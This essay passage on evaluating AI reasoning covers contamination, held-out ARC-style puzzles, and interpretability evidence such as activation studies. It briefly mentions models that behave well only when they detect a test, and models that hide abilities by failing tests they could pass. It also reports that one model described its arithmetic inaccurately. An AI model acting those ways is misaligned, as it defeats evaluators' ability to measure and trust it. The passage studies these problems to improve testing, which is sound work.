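| Predictions for new tasks | A wrong explanation of past success | Rival explanations that predict the same result |

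The standard way to deal with contamination is to test models on held-out questions. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight reasoning models averaged 54 percent on the original puzzles, which had been public since 2023, and 31 percent on the new ones. Contamination could explain part of this gap, but some of the new puzzles are probably harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver must draw the total as coloured stripes over the original grid. Measuring how much harder the new puzzles are would require human scores on both sets.

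New questions don't expose a shortcut if they share the old ones' flaw. A thousand new photographs from the same clinic would still show rulers next to the suspicious moles. The tester has to break the link between rulers and suspicious moles, by cropping out the rulers or adding them to pictures of harmless growths.

Bean and colleagues point out that human exams rarely include the same question in several wordings, but small changes in wording can affect a model's answer. Repeating questions like this would waste a student's time, but it is easy and informative with a model.

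Testing the same rule several times also helps. Mondorf and colleagues followed each puzzle's three examples with ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across puzzles, it would have solved all ten in about 1 percent (0.635¹⁰). It therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others, and a single test grid can't distinguish the two.

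Varying the task instead of repeating it also helps expose failures. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five parts and tested it again. Trying five different uses of a rule once each exposed a failure 25.5 percent of the time, while trying one use five times did so 20.2 percent of the time. The advantage is small, and with only 20 puzzles it could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points.

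A prediction is most convincing when the tester writes it down before running the test. Someone who suspected that Gemini was using the size-sorting rule could predict that it would succeed whenever the top and bottom objects were the smallest and fail otherwise. A handful of new grids would be enough to check this.

### What a look inside adds

Interpretability researchers study a model's mechanisms by recording its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and sometimes changing them to see how the answer changes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum. Another used the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit is enough to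 pick out 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one instead of this two-part calculation.

The mechanism showed that the model wasn't simply recalling whole sums, so there was good reason to expect correct answers for pairs that nobody had tried. It didn't change the judgement that the model could add two-digit numbers, which anyone could check by asking. A tester could even try all 8,100 ordered pairs, so knowing the mechanism would be more valuable for a task with too many cases to test.

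To study models that solve grid puzzles, Mondorf and colleagues recorded a model's activations just after it had read a puzzle's three examples, and averaged them over eight sets of examples. Then they compared puzzles in threes. Suppose puzzles A and B both require moving objects, while C requires recolouring them. If the model represents the type of action, A's activations should be closer to B's than to C's, which would happen half the time by chance.

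They did the same with VARC, a small model that they had trained only on these puzzles, using a set of numbers it learns for each puzzle. The table shows how often puzzles with a shared property were closer together:

| Shared property | Qwen3.5-27B, at its clearest layer | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action (such as moving or recolouring) | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept (such as "inside and outside") | 64.5% | 70.8% |
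| Layout of the grid | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Which objects the rule applies to | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| *Test grids solved* | *63.5%* | *17.6%* |

Both models grouped puzzles mainly by action. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure for this grouping fell by less than two points when the researchers compared only puzzles with similar colours, sizes and numbers of changed cells, so similarities in how the grids looked don't fully explain it. This is decent evidence that the model registers what happens to the objects, even in puzzles that look quite different.

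It is poor evidence of how well a model solves puzzles, though. VARC's groups were tidier than Qwen3.5-27B's, but VARC solved far fewer grids. The numbers come from different kinds of model, so they aren't strictly comparable, but someone who saw only the first four rows might well have picked the wrong model as the better solver. Mondorf and colleagues also say their evidence is correlational. They didn't change the activations, so they can't tell whether the models use these groupings to produce answers.

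The findings can still suggest predictions to test. Qwen3.5-27B's activations only weakly reflected which objects a rule applied to. If this is a real weakness, the model should often perform the right action on the wrong objects. A researcher could check this by sorting its wrong answers by type of error, without examining its activations again.

The best argument for internal evidence is that testers can't try every condition. Two mechanisms may give identical answers in every test and different ones later, as Block's lookup table would once a conversation ran longer than the table covered. A doctor who knew that a program looked for rulers could predict that it would fail on home photographs before any patient relied on it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is an even harder case, because more tests of the same kind would give the same misleading result.

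The main objection to relying on internal evidence is that researchers have to interpret it, and they check their interpretations against behaviour. For example, they call a pattern of activations a "ruler detector" because it appears when the model sees rulers and suppressing it changes the model's diagnosis. Shah and colleagues note that the parts of a language model don't correspond neatly to psychological ideas such as working memory, and that the choice of layer or measure can change the results. They therefore recommend disabling the relevant part and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Outsiders usually can't do this with commercial models because they have no access to the activations.

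Internal evidence is still useful even though, as this reply shows, it depends on behavioural evidence. Engineers learned what cracks mean by watching cracked beams break, and they can now identify an unsafe bridge before it collapses. Similarly, researchers could validate a ruler detector on the photographs they have, then use it to predict errors on photographs they haven't yet collected. Their confidence should depend on how often such predictions have been correct, and few have been tested so far for language models.

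Internal evidence is also more useful when a model fails than when it succeeds, because a failure is weaker evidence about ability. If researchers found that a model had worked out the right answers to a chemistry test internally but still failed it, they would have good reason to doubt its score and could look for a prompt that gets the model to give those answers.
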